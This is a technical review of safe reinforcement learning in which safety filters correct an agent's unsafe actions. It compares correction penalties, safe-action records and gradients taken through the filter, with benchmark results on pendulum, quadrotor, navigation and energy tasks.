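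Krasowski and colleagues also found that projection often left the system near the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step, and that small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Random actions are not always the best replacement, however. Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which a backup controller did better.

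Masking gave mixed results. It produced TD3's best average on the quadrotor, −0.16, but continuous PPO managed only −0.43 with it.

### Results for each record

The researchers tested the trained quadrotor policies for 30 episodes with the filter still on. The first table covers projection and gives the average reward, its standard deviation, and the share of steps where the filter changed the action.

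| Algorithm | Plain | Penalized | Safe-action | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 ± 0.10, 47% | −0.33 ± 0.07, 44% | −0.44 ± 0.00, 68% | −0.39 ± 0.07, 57% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 ± 0.14, 46% | −0.24 ± 0.13, 2% | −0.44 ± 0.01, 74% | −0.35 ± 0.11, 16% |
| TD3 | −0.25 ± 0.05, 26% | −0.22 ± 0.03, 26% | −0.21 ± 0.03, 28% | −0.21 ± 0.04, 28% |
| DQN | −0.09 ± 0.06, 12% | −0.05 ± 0.00, 0% | −0.06 ± 0.02, 0% | −0.05 ± 0.01, 0% |
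| SAC | −0.20 ± 0.01, 52% | −0.19 ± 0.00, 49% | −0.19 ± 0.00, 49% | −0.20 ± 0.01, 49% |

The second covers random replacement. The standard deviations were at most 0.06 for the off-policy algorithms but as high as 0.16 for PPO.

| Algorithm | Plain | Penalized | Safe-action | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
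| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.06, 0% | −0.07, 1% | −0.07, 0% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |

Adding the penalty to plain records raised the five algorithms' average reward from −0.24 to −0.21 with projection and from −0.18 to −0.16 with random replacement. With random replacement, the gain came entirely from PPO, and none of the three off-policy algorithms improved. With projection, all three improved, though SAC gained only 0.01.

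With the projection filter, the off-policy algorithms averaged −0.15 using penalized, safe-action or combined records, compared with −0.18 using plain records. So a penalty and a stored demonstration helped equally, and using both didn't help more. The penalty did little to reduce how much TD3 and SAC depended on the filter, which still changed about a quarter of TD3's actions and half of SAC's.

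PPO did poorly whenever it learned from safe actions alone. In all four cases its average was between −0.42 and −0.44, and the filter changed at least 68% of its actions. The deviations were 0.02 or less, so the policies were consistently poor. These results fit the bias described above, although the experiment did not measure it directly.

Krasowski and colleagues concluded from the training curves that safe-action records help with projection but hurt with replacement. They suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the executed action is less likely to have come from the policy. The test results fit this less well. On the quadrotor, PPO did equally badly with both filters. On the pendulum, PPO with safe-action records and projection averaged −1.14 for continuous actions and −0.52 for discrete ones, while random replacement gave −0.13 and −0.09. The choice of algorithm seems to matter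 more than the choice of filter, which is in line with their advice to use the penalty where possible and reserve safe-action records for off-policy algorithms.

The pendulum task is otherwise too easy to show a difference between the ways of recording a corrected action. When projection or random replacement corrected their actions, TD3, SAC and DQN averaged between −0.07 and −0.10 whichever way the actions were recorded.

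The quadrotor differences are also small compared with the effect of having a filter. Without one, TD3 averaged −0.90 and had a violation rate of 95%. With the projection filter, the way the corrected action was recorded changed TD3's average by at most 0.04. The standard deviations are only a rough guide to reliability, since they come from test episodes and may mix differences between training runs with differences between episodes.

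### Why the penalty did better than in the crossing task

The conflict can't be due to the algorithm alone. Chen and Liu used TD3 with a projection filter, and on the quadrotor the same combination scored slightly better with the penalty (−0.22) than without it (−0.25). That gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the plain result, so the safest conclusion is that the penalty didn't harm TD3. Recording the safe action helped TD3 with a projection filter in both studies, but far less on the quadrotor than in the crossing.

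The form of the penalty also differed. Chen and Liu used a squared penalty, while the other study used a constant one. A constant penalty contains less information because it changes only at the edge of the safe range, but it came with better results. This counts against the idea that the crossing agent failed because its penalty contained too little information. A constant penalty has the advantage of a fixed maximum per step, while a squared one can grow large enough to outweigh the task reward. Neither study compared the two forms, and without knowing the size of *c*, we can't separate the effect of form from that of size.

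A constant penalty helped PPO on the quadrotor, but it can also fail. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on a simulated navigation task and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time a backup controller took over. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of takeovers. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding takeovers above everything else, and its performance on the task fell sharply.

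That makes the task a plausible explanation. A drone hovering at its target is best placed to earn reward and needs little correction, so the reward and the penalty favour the same behaviour, but the crossing vehicle has to go where corrections happen. The drone's dense reward may also matter, because the drone loses reward on every step it spends away from its target, while the crossing vehicle loses nothing by waiting at the start.

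The data can't separate these two explanations, because both of Krasowski and colleagues' tasks combine balancing with a dense reward, and the crossing task combines navigation with a sparse one. Yang and colleagues' navigation experiment gives some support to the reward-density explanation, since their robot earned reward for progress and benefited from a penalty. But they also used a different algorithm and a different penalty. A direct test would reward the crossing vehicle for each metre of progress and leave everything else unchanged. It would also need more than ten runs per method.

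### Building past corrections into the controller

On-policy algorithms may still be able to learn from corrections, despite PPO's poor results with safe-action records. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried a different approach, RL-CBF, in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They trained a second network to predict the filter's corrections and added its output to the policy's.

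In the running example, the policy first proposes 3, the filter adds a correction of −2, and the system executes 1. After this round of training, the second network learns to output −2 in that state. In the next round the controller adds the two outputs before the filter checks the result. If the policy still outputs 3, the sum is 1 and the filter has nothing to do. If the policy now outputs 3.4, the sum is 1.4 and the filter adds −0.4, so the second network's new target is −2.4. In general,

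executed action = policy output + predicted past corrections + new correction

The predicted correction is meant to make the algorithm search for improvements around 1. With an ordinary filter, it keeps searching around 3, an action the system never executes. This is a form of copying, but the target is the correction, and the copying happens outside the policy network.

An exact version would have to store every earlier policy and recalculate each of its corrections, so Cheng and colleagues used a network to approximate the sum. The approximation doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter still checks the final action. However, they also proved a limit on how much performance can fall from one round to the next with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm, and that limit may not hold with the approximation.

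They tested the method with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the off-policy algorithm that TD3 extends. One task was to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were 40% too large. The filter was a control barrier function, and a separate statistical model learned the errors in the physical model during training. With the filter, both algorithms quickly came close to the best possible reward and never left the safe region. TRPO and DDPG without a filter left it repeatedly, and only sometimes found an equally good controller. In the first round the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the last round the combined output of the two networks was safe by itself, and the filter made no corrections.

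The other task was to drive the fourth car in a line of five, saving fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from its neighbours. RL-CBF caused no violations, while almost every trial without a filter had collisions. TRPO learned faster with RL-CBF than without it. DDPG never found a good policy with or without it, which shows that a controller can stay safe throughout training and still fail to learn its task.

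Cheng and colleagues compared their method only with algorithms that had no filter. They did not test a filter without the second network, so the experiments can't show how much of the faster learning came from reusing corrections.

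## How projection removes the learning signal, and what restores it

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, off-policy agents behind a projection filter did slightly worse with plain records than with penalized or safe-action ones. Markgraf and colleagues worked out that this happens because projection can leave the policy with no indication of which way to move, even when the critic is accurate. They compared three remedies: a correction penalty in the reward, a copying loss that pulls each proposal towards the safe action, and a second critic that predicts future penalties. Each remedy matched or beat the others on at least one task, but some made learning worse on other tasks. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent may need none of these remedies in the long run, so the remedies matter mainly for how quickly and reliably it learns.

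### The flat critic

Take the earlier example, in which every action up to 1 is safe, and suppose that executing action *x* is worth −*x*². The best action is then 0. Without a filter, a proposal of 3 would be worth −9, and the slope of −6 at that point would move the policy down towards 0. With the filter, proposals of 1.5, 3 and 5 all lead to the execution of 1, so each is worth −1:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, 1) for every *a* ≥ 1

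The slope at 3 is now 0, so TD3's update is also 0. The policy keeps proposing 3, even though proposing 0 would earn more.

When an action has several components, the critic is flat only in directions perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. If the first component must be at most 1, the filter changes (3, 2), (4, 2) and (9, 2) to (1, 2). The policy can still learn about the second component but not the first. If both components must be at most 1, the filter changes every proposal with both above 1 to the corner (1, 1), and the critic is flat in both directions. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for any convex safe set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

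They also showed the effect in a single state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic on random actions in that state, then moved a proposed action up the critic's gradient for 50 steps. The proposed action reached the best safe action without a filter, but with the filter it stopped outside the safe set, and projecting it from there would not have produced the best safe action.

The flat region does less harm when the best safe action lies on the edge. If executing *x* were worth *x*, a proposal of 3 would be projected to 1, the best safe action. The region is also exactly flat only if the critic is perfect. A neural network tends to fit a smooth curve through its data, so some slope may remain beyond 1. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an inaccurate critic can therefore help here.

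### Passing gradients through the projection

The designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then scores only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection. By the chain rule, the update is the product of three slopes:

(slope of *Q* at *ā*) × (slope of *ā* with respect to *a*) × (slope of *a* with respect to θ)

In the example, the slope of −*x*² at the executed action of 1 is −2, which correctly points towards 0. But the filter computes *ā* = min(*a*, 1), whose slope is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. At a proposal of 3, the product of the two slopes is 0, so the policy again does not change.

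With several components, the middle slope is a matrix called the Jacobian. If only the first of two components has a limit and the proposal exceeds it, the Jacobian is

*J* = [0 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying by this matrix erases the first component of the critic's slope and keeps the second. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-deficient: its rank, the number of independent directions it preserves, is 1 instead of 2. At a corner where both limits apply, the rank is 0. In a demonstration based on a navigation task, the proposal became stuck at a corner for this reason.

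The zeros in the Jacobian come from the geometry of the projection, so they don't depend on how accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected differentiating through the filter to do worse than ordinary filtered training unless the designer added a remedy. They also proved that the best achievable return is the same in both set-ups, because a given policy and filter behave identically whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment.

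For some algorithms, the whole training process is identical too. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm whose critic, like PPO's, scores states. A2C never uses the critic's slope with respect to the action, so the position of the filter makes no difference. Aliasing still weakens its learning. If proposals vary randomly around 3, as in the earlier PPO example, only about 2% fall below 1, and only those can show that a smaller action would be better.

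### Three remedies

The first remedy is the squared correction penalty, *w*‖*a* − *ā*‖². Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the expected sum of this penalty and all later ones, discounted like rewards. The critic then learns *Q* − *P*, which slopes downwards where *Q* alone is flat.

This remedy doesn't work if gradients pass through the projection. The critic receives only the safe action, and the projection's Jacobian removes the component of the critic's gradient that the policy needs, whatever the reward contains. The other two remedies were designed for this case and bypass the Jacobian.

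The distance loss adds a term to the policy's own training objective:

*L* = *w*‖μ(*s*) − *ā*‖²

Here *ā* is the projection of the policy's current output μ(*s*). This is a copying loss whose demonstration is the filter's response to the latest proposal rather than a stored action. Markgraf and colleagues took it from 2021 work on energy optimization by Bingqing Chen and colleagues.

The penalty critic is their own proposal. It is a second network that estimates *P* alone and takes the proposed action as its input. Its training target is

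*w*‖*a* − *ā*‖² + γ*P*(*s′*, *a′*)

The policy moves up the slope of the task critic, through the projection, and down the slope of the penalty critic, which does not pass through it. For a policy with one definite action per state, such as TD3's, the resulting push on the proposal is:

| Set-up | Push on the proposal *a* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary filtered training | ∂*Q*/∂*a* |
| Ordinary training with correction penalty | ∂*Q*/∂*a* − ∂*P*/∂*a* |
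| Gradient through the filter | *J* ∂*Q*/∂*ā* |
| Gradient through the filter with distance loss | *J* ∂*Q*/∂*ā* − 2*w*(*a* − *ā*) |
| Gradient through the filter with penalty critic | *J* ∂*Q*/∂*ā* − ∂*P*/∂*a* |

If there are no later corrections, every remedy adds the same push of −4*w* at a proposal of 3, as in the earlier single-step comparison. The remedies differ near the edge of the safe set and over longer periods.

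### Why the distance loss stops at the edge

The distance loss is 0 for every safe action, and its gradient shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit of 1. With small steps, a proposal that starts at 3 gets ever closer to 1 but does not cross it. The task critic would move the proposal further, towards 0, but its gradient has no effect until the proposal is below 1. The distance loss alone does not move the proposal past the limit, though an overshoot or an update for a similar state may.

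The penalty for the present step also shrinks to 0 at the limit. What can push the policy further inside is the part of *P* that comes from later steps. Suppose *w* is 1 and γ is 0.9. Executing 1 leads to a state where the next proposal needs a correction of 2, while executing 0.5 leads to one where it needs a correction of 1, and no corrections follow after that. Both actions are safe now, but their expected penalties differ:

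*P*(*s*, 1) = 0 + 0.9 × 2² = 3.6

*P*(*s*, 0.5) = 0 + 0.9 × 1² = 0.9

The slope of *P* therefore moves the policy from 1 towards 0.5. A driver who accelerates as hard as the limit allows may have to brake sharply a moment later, and *P* takes that braking into account. The distance loss is 0 for both actions.

In the single-state demonstrations, the distance loss brought the proposal to the edge of the safe set, while the penalty critic brought it inside. Going inside helps only if the best action is there. When the best route runs close to an obstacle, expected future penalties can push the agent off that route.

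### Four tasks and four weights

Markgraf and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated tasks. Two involve balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, like those in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. In these two, safety and task performance mostly require the same behaviour. In a third task, navigation, a point-shaped robot must take the shortest path to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always lies between the start and the goal. The best safe actions in this task therefore tend to be on the edge of the safe set.

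In the fourth task, energy management, the agent controls a building's battery and heat pump using forecasts of the weather, solar power, demand and electricity prices. It has to keep the indoor temperature close to a set point at low cost, while the filter keeps the temperature between 18 and 24 degrees. The safety and performance goals conflict only some of the time.

The researchers trained TD3 and A2C on every task with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They trained each combination seven times and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds. They chose the algorithms' other settings without a filter and kept them fixed, so no method had settings chosen to suit it.

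### Results with TD3

The table gives mean returns, and values closer to zero are better. For methods that have a weight, it gives the mean returns at the best and worst of the four weights.

| TD3 | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filtered training | −11.5 | −49.4 | −16.1 | −34.2 |
| With correction penalty | −13.2 to −45.5 | −42.8 to −49.8 | −18.7 to −23.1 | −32.7 to −48.1 |
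| Gradient through the filter | −10.5 | −66.3 | −26.5 | −51.3 |
| With distance loss | −8.1 to −8.8 | −49.3 to −66.9 | −13.6 to −21.6 | −26.1 to −28.9 |
| With penalty critic | −7.5 to −9.6 | −44.3 to −62.5 | −12.6 to −14.6 | −31.0 to −42.0 |

Without a remedy, differentiating through the filter performed clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. Several runs never converged, which fits the prediction about the Jacobian. Ordinary filtered training had no such failures, apparently because its critics were imperfect enough for learning to continue.

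The correction penalty clearly helped only on the quadrotor. On the pendulum and the energy task, all four penalty weights gave a lower return than no penalty. The pendulum's return fell most at a weight of 2, from −11.5 to −45.5. Even without a penalty, the filter averaged only 0.01 corrections per test episode on the pendulum.

Fewer corrections did not reliably mean better performance. On the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 cut corrections from 17 per episode to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the quadrotor, the distance loss at a weight of 2 raised the return from −66.3 to −49.3, although the filter still changed the action on about 193 steps per episode, compared with 200 before. This would be expected from a method that leaves proposals just outside the edge.

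Of the two remedies for differentiated filters, the penalty critic's best result was better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, while the distance loss's was better on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best actions lie. The penalty critic can move the policy into the interior of the safe set, which helps with balancing, while the distance loss moves it more directly to the edge, which is enough for navigation. On the pendulum and navigation tasks, the distance loss was also the least sensitive to its weight, but on the quadrotor it had almost no effect at a weight of 0.1.

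The correction penalty and the penalty critic both account for future penalties, but their results on the energy task differed considerably. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the correction penalty makes a single network learn task rewards and penalties together, so large penalties can reduce its accuracy on the task.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Standard deviations in navigation were mostly between 15 and 23, partly because some starting positions are harder than others. Comparing the best of four weights also favours the methods that have a weight, since the others had only one chance. The researchers' statistical tests support the more limited conclusion that, on every task, at least one remedy for the differentiated filter did as well as the correction penalty or better.

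### Results with A2C

For A2C, the penalty critic is equivalent to the correction penalty. The distance loss acts on the mean of the policy's distribution.

| A2C | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | −177.1 | −66.1 | −14.1 | −19.5 |
| With correction penalty | −24.6 to −156.4 | −50.3 to −52.8 | −13.4 to −14.1 | −22.0 to −56.1 |
| With distance loss | −7.1 to −8.0 | −58.6 to −67.6 | unclear | −24.8 to −40.7 |

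On the pendulum, A2C failed to learn the task with the filter alone, and the filter changed about 170 actions per episode. A penalty weight of 0.5 raised the return to −24.6, but a weight of 2 gave only −156.4. The distance loss solved the task at all four weights. On the quadrotor, the correction penalty was better at every weight.

The distance-loss results for the energy task are unclear because the published figures are identical to those for TD3, which looks like a copying error. The same table gives different results for the correction penalty and the penalty critic, although the two should be equivalent for A2C.

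In navigation, both remedies lowered A2C's return at every weight. The correction penalty even increased the number of corrections per episode, from 57 without it to 66 at a weight of 0.1 and 100 at weights of 1 and 2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task, and to how well A2C did without help.

Randomness in the proposals may also lead an agent to aim beyond the limit. Suppose that 1 is both the limit and the best action, and that proposals have a standard deviation of 1. With a mean of 3, the filter turns nearly every proposal into exactly 1, and the average executed action is 0.99. With a mean of 1, half the proposals fall below the limit, and the average drops to 0.60. An agent can therefore do better in training by aiming well beyond the limit, because the filter then removes most of the randomness. Both remedies discourage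 this. The correction penalty also favours a mean some way inside the limit, because it applies to individual random proposals.

### The cost of differentiating through the filter

Differentiating through the filter made TD3 training take about 3.6 times as long as ordinary filtered training in navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy task, for the same number of steps. The navigation filter only has to find the closest point in a known set of safe actions. The other filters have to check that every state the system might reach next is safe, which is a larger optimization problem to solve and differentiate. Adding a correction penalty to ordinary training took no measurable extra time.

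For a convex safe set, the slope of the distance loss with respect to the proposal is 2*w*(*a* − *ā*), which requires the projected action but not the projection's Jacobian, which is slow to compute. A designer could therefore add this loss to ordinary filtered training with TD3 by computing a projection for each proposal in the training batch. Markgraf and colleagues did not test that combination. They recommend ordinary filtered training as a strong baseline, especially where a suitable weight is hard to find, and the differentiated versions where better performance justifies the computing time.

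### Why the best safe policy needs no penalty

The flat critic may seem to contradict the theorem by Oh and colleagues, which guarantees that plain records are enough in the long run. The proof explains why it does not. Because a perfect filter leaves every safe proposal alone, the executed action ranges over exactly the safe actions as the proposal ranges over all possible ones. The highest value over all proposals must equal the highest value over safe actions:

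max over all *a* of *Q*(*s*, *ā*) = max over safe *x* of *Q*(*s*, *x*)

In the example, both sides are 0, and an agent can get that value by proposing 0. Aliasing makes many proposals equally good, but it doesn't remove the best one. Oh and colleagues apply this equality at every step in the equation that defines the best return from each state. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the filtered problem and the original safe problem have the same best return.

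The theorem guarantees convergence only if the algorithm still meets its usual requirements behind the filter, such as trying every action often enough. Tabular Q-learning, which the theorem covers, stores a separate value for each state and action. Once it has tried proposals of 0 and 3, it can compare their values of 0 and −1 directly, without a slope. TD3 relies on the slope, which is 0 at a proposal of 3. The theorem doesn't guarantee that TD3 will escape, and it sets no limit on how long any algorithm takes.

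A similar argument applies to the correction penalty. A policy that proposes the best safe action in every state never incurs the penalty, so it earns the full safe return, and no other policy can earn more because the penalty only subtracts. In principle, then, even a large weight doesn't change which policy is best, provided the policy outputs one definite action. TD3's poor result on the pendulum at a weight of 2 therefore probably came from failing to find the best policy. The argument doesn't cover a policy that must stay partly random, because random proposals near the limit will sometimes incur the penalty.

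The theorem also requires the filter to be as permissive as safety allows. A filter that blocks some safe actions can make the best safe policy impossible to execute. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

Their experiments are only a limited test of projection, because their filters replace unsafe proposals with a fallback action, which may be much worse for the task than the closest safe action. If the fallback in the example were to brake at −3, every proposal above 1 would be worth −9, while a proposal just below 1 would be worth about −1. The critic would still be flat above the limit, but an algorithm with random proposals, such as the SAC they used, could detect the large difference between the two sides of the limit. Their agents matched or exceeded the return of unfiltered SAC on both tasks.

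### Training without a safety term

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, published in October 2026, applied the theorem to a filter that the system learns for itself. The task policy trains with PPO on the task reward alone, with no penalty and no copying loss. Safety appears only in the training of the filter. A safety critic, *H*(*s*, *a*), estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the system then behaves as safely as possible, with values of 0 or less meaning no violation. A second network changes the proposal and trains to minimise

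‖*ā* − *a*‖² + λ max(0, *H*(*s*, *ā*) + δ)

The first part keeps the change small. The second, weighted by λ, raises the loss when the executed action comes within a margin δ of predicted harm. If no safe action exists, a large λ pushes the filter towards the least harmful one.

In one test, a point moving along a line had to stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, although the reward kept rising up to a distance of 2. The average return over three training runs was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the optimal controller. The point never broke the limit when it started from a state where it could stay safe. In another test, the method kept a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of protected areas in 99.95% of walking trials and retained 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy.

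Training the policy behind the filter greatly improved its results. When Zhang and colleagues removed this part of the training, the return on the line task fell to −230.5. On a car-circling task from the task family that Oh and colleagues used, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. An agent can therefore adapt to a filter through the task reward alone.

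These results support the theorem's claim about final performance, but they are weaker evidence about learning speed. The baselines included a violation penalty but no correction penalty, and no experiment added a penalty or distance loss to the new method to test whether it learned faster. The line task also favours projection, because the most rewarding safe behaviour is to press against the limit. Because the learned filter is only approximately perfect, the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety or performance of the deployed system.

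### The anticipation loss

A second study from October 2026 took the opposite approach. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and added a form of distance loss, which they call an anticipation loss:

*L* = 0.01‖μ(*s*) − *ā*‖²

Here μ(*s*) is the mean of the policy's proposals, and *ā* is the filtered version of one random proposal. The aim is to keep the policy close to the actions the robot executes. Smaller corrections also make the filter more accurate, because it relies on a straight-line approximation of safety around the proposed action.

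The design avoids much of the computation that Markgraf and colleagues reported. The filter imposes a single linear condition on the action, so a short formula gives the corrected action and its derivative, with no optimization problem to solve at each step.

The loss still covers only the present step, but the filter's safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright over a set number of future steps. The filter can therefore change an action well before a fall. In tests with pushes on flat ground, the critic predicted falls about 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, in advance on average. When Ju and colleagues compared several prediction horizons, 25 steps worked best, while 50 tended to make the filter too cautious and lower the return.

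In the one-dimensional example with an exact filter, this loss would not move the policy away from the limit and into the safe set. When a random proposal exceeds 1, the filter returns 1 and the loss is proportional to (μ(*s*) − 1)², which pulls the mean towards 1 even from a safe value such as 0.9. When the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged and the loss depends only on the random noise, so its gradient with respect to the mean is zero if gradients pass through the filter.

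The robot stayed upright more often than one trained with PPO alone or with PPO and a different learned filter. The advantage held under random action noise and external pushes, on flat and uneven ground. But these comparisons changed the safety critic, the filter and the training loss together, so they don't show how much the anticipation loss contributed. The loss's small weight isn't enough to judge its contribution either, because its influence also depends on the size of the corrections and of PPO's own updates.

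## A drone trained with different penalty weights

Markgraf and colleagues tried correction penalty weights from 0.1 to 2, and the best weight varied by task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested weights from 0.1 to 100 on a drone flying a figure-eight. Training succeeded at every weight, and with the safety filter on, the best and worst average returns differed by less than 6%. With the filter off, drones trained at the two lower weights could barely fly, while those trained at the two higher weights earned the same average return as they had with it on. The best weight therefore depends on whether the filter will stay in place after training.

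### The task and the filter

The drone was a Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor, and most of the experiments took place in simulation. It had 5 seconds to fly once around a figure-eight measuring 2 metres, 0.5 metres and 1 metre along its three axes. The policy chose 50 actions per second, so a flight had 250 steps. The drone could earn a reward of at most 1 per step, so the highest possible return was 250.

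No drone can earn that maximum safely, because the position limits are 5% tighter than the figure-eight. A point that moves back and forth in a sine wave spends about a fifth of its time in the outer 5% of its range, so the task regularly conflicts with the safety limits. There are also limits on the drone's speed, tilt and rotation rates.

The filter used model predictive control. It planned 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, and allowed for a bounded error in its model of the drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also softened the limits so that when no plan met all of them, the filter would accept a small violation instead of failing to return an action. A few violations could therefore occur even with the filter on.

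The learning algorithm was PPO, with five training runs per method. Two established safe-learning algorithms, constrained policy optimization and Safe Explorer, did not converge on this task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues think they failed because the task has too many dimensions and staying safe in it is too difficult.

### Three changes to training

The researchers made three changes to standard training, and tested every combination of them.

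Filtering actions means that the drone executes the filter's safe action, though PPO's training record keeps the proposal.

Penalizing corrections with the squared correction penalty doesn't require the drone to execute the safe action. In the running example, the drone can execute its proposed action, 3, and still receive a penalty of 4 times the weight. The filter then only assesses the proposed action, and the agent experiences that action's real consequences.

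Safe resetting controls where episodes begin. A random starting state can meet every limit and still make a violation unavoidable. For example, a drone 1 centimetre from the edge of the allowed region and moving outwards at 2 metres per second will cross the edge within one step. The researchers therefore drew a random state, checked whether the filter could find a safe plan from it, and drew again if it could not.

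With a penalty weight of 1, the Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues experiments gave these results:

- Penalizing corrections reduced violations during training, made the flight smoother and raised the return.
- Safe resetting made learning much faster and raised the return.
- Filtering actions cut training violations to almost zero, especially in combination with safe resetting.

Using all three gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest training violations of the eight set-ups, but only the third-smoothest flight. The large gain from safe resetting matters for any comparison of teaching methods, because safe resetting only keeps the agent from spending training time in states it cannot recover from and gives it no information about which action is safe.

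### Results at each weight

The researchers then compared two groups of agents. The first group trained with all three changes and a correction penalty weight of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The second group had standard training, without the filter or safe resetting, and received a violation penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each step that broke a limit.

The researchers tested every policy from the same 100 safe starting states. The returns below leave out all penalties, and the ± values are standard deviations. Jerkiness measures how sharply the executed actions change from step to step. They calculated it by dividing each change by the length of a step, adding up the squares over the whole flight and taking the square root.

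| Penalty in training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Violation, 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Violation, 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Violation, 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Correction, 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
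| Correction, 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Correction, 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Correction, 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best correction weight gave a return about 7% higher than standard training without a penalty, but only 2% higher than standard training with the best violation penalty. The 2% gap is 3.8 points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of about 14. Those deviations combine differences between training runs with differences between starting states, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking would hold in five new runs.

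A larger weight made the flight smoother in both groups, but the smoothest policy was not the best at the task. Among the correction weights, 1 gave the highest return, though it produced a jerkier flight than a violation penalty of 0.1.

### What happened without the filter

At a correction weight of 0.1, the average return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when the researchers removed the filter. A drone that tracked the figure-eight perfectly for 11 steps, less than a quarter of a second, and then earned nothing would score about the same. These policies had learned to propose actions that the filter could turn into a good flight, but had not learned to fly the course safely without it.

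A likely reason is that the reward depends only on the drone's position. A quadrotor tips over unless its controller keeps balancing the rotors, but if the filter prevents excessive tilt, the policy can earn nearly full reward without learning to prevent it, and a small penalty adds little incentive to learn.

At a penalty weight of 1, the standard deviation of the returns (44.8) is larger than their average (31.2). Since returns can't be negative, this indicates that most flights scored very little and a few scored much higher.

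At a weight of 10, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, but the filter still made a difference, because the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 when it was off. About 5% of the unfiltered flights may have failed almost immediately while the rest averaged about 222. If so, most flights did better without the filter because they could follow the figure-eight past the limits, and a few crashes cancelled the gain. The average and the spread were both similar with the filter on and off only at a weight of 100, which had the lowest filtered return of the four weights.

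A high return without the filter doesn't mean a policy is safe. Every policy broke limits when it flew without the filter, including those trained at a weight of 100, although larger weights of either penalty led to fewer violations. The policies from standard training had the highest unfiltered returns partly because nothing kept them inside the limits. Turning the filter on lowered those returns by about 22 points for the policies trained without a penalty and by about 8 for those with a violation penalty of 1. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place even after training with a correction penalty.

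Later researchers have differed on whether to keep the filter at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that compete against an opponent and use the same filter in training and deployment. This is meant to teach the policy strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, which an opponent might otherwise exploit. Yang and colleagues aim for policies that need no filter at deployment. Their navigation robot did much better without the filter after training with a penalty, and they also tested the approach on a real robot climbing stairs. On the drone task, a correction weight of 1 would have been the best choice for a system that keeps its filter, but disastrous for one that removes it. Using a weight of 10 instead would have lowered filtered return by only 3.4 points.

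### Why a larger violation penalty failed

Standard training did not converge when the violation penalty was above 1, perhaps because the penalties outweighed the reward for tracking. At a penalty of 1, the drone broke a limit on 74.5% of training steps, so the penalty averaged about 0.75 per step, close to the most reward the drone could earn. At a penalty of 10 and the same violation rate, the average would be about 7.5 per step, and differences in tracking would hardly affect the total. This practical limit is separate from the question of how large a penalty has to be in theory.

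The violation penalty also did little for safety during training. The best weight, 0.1, lowered the share of steps with a violation from 82.8% to 67.0%, and a weight of 1 did worse. The agents had no filter, they could start in hopeless states, and the figure-eight leads outside the limits, so violations were very common. The researchers could not use the usual technique of ending an episode at the first violation, because without a filter it prevented convergence.

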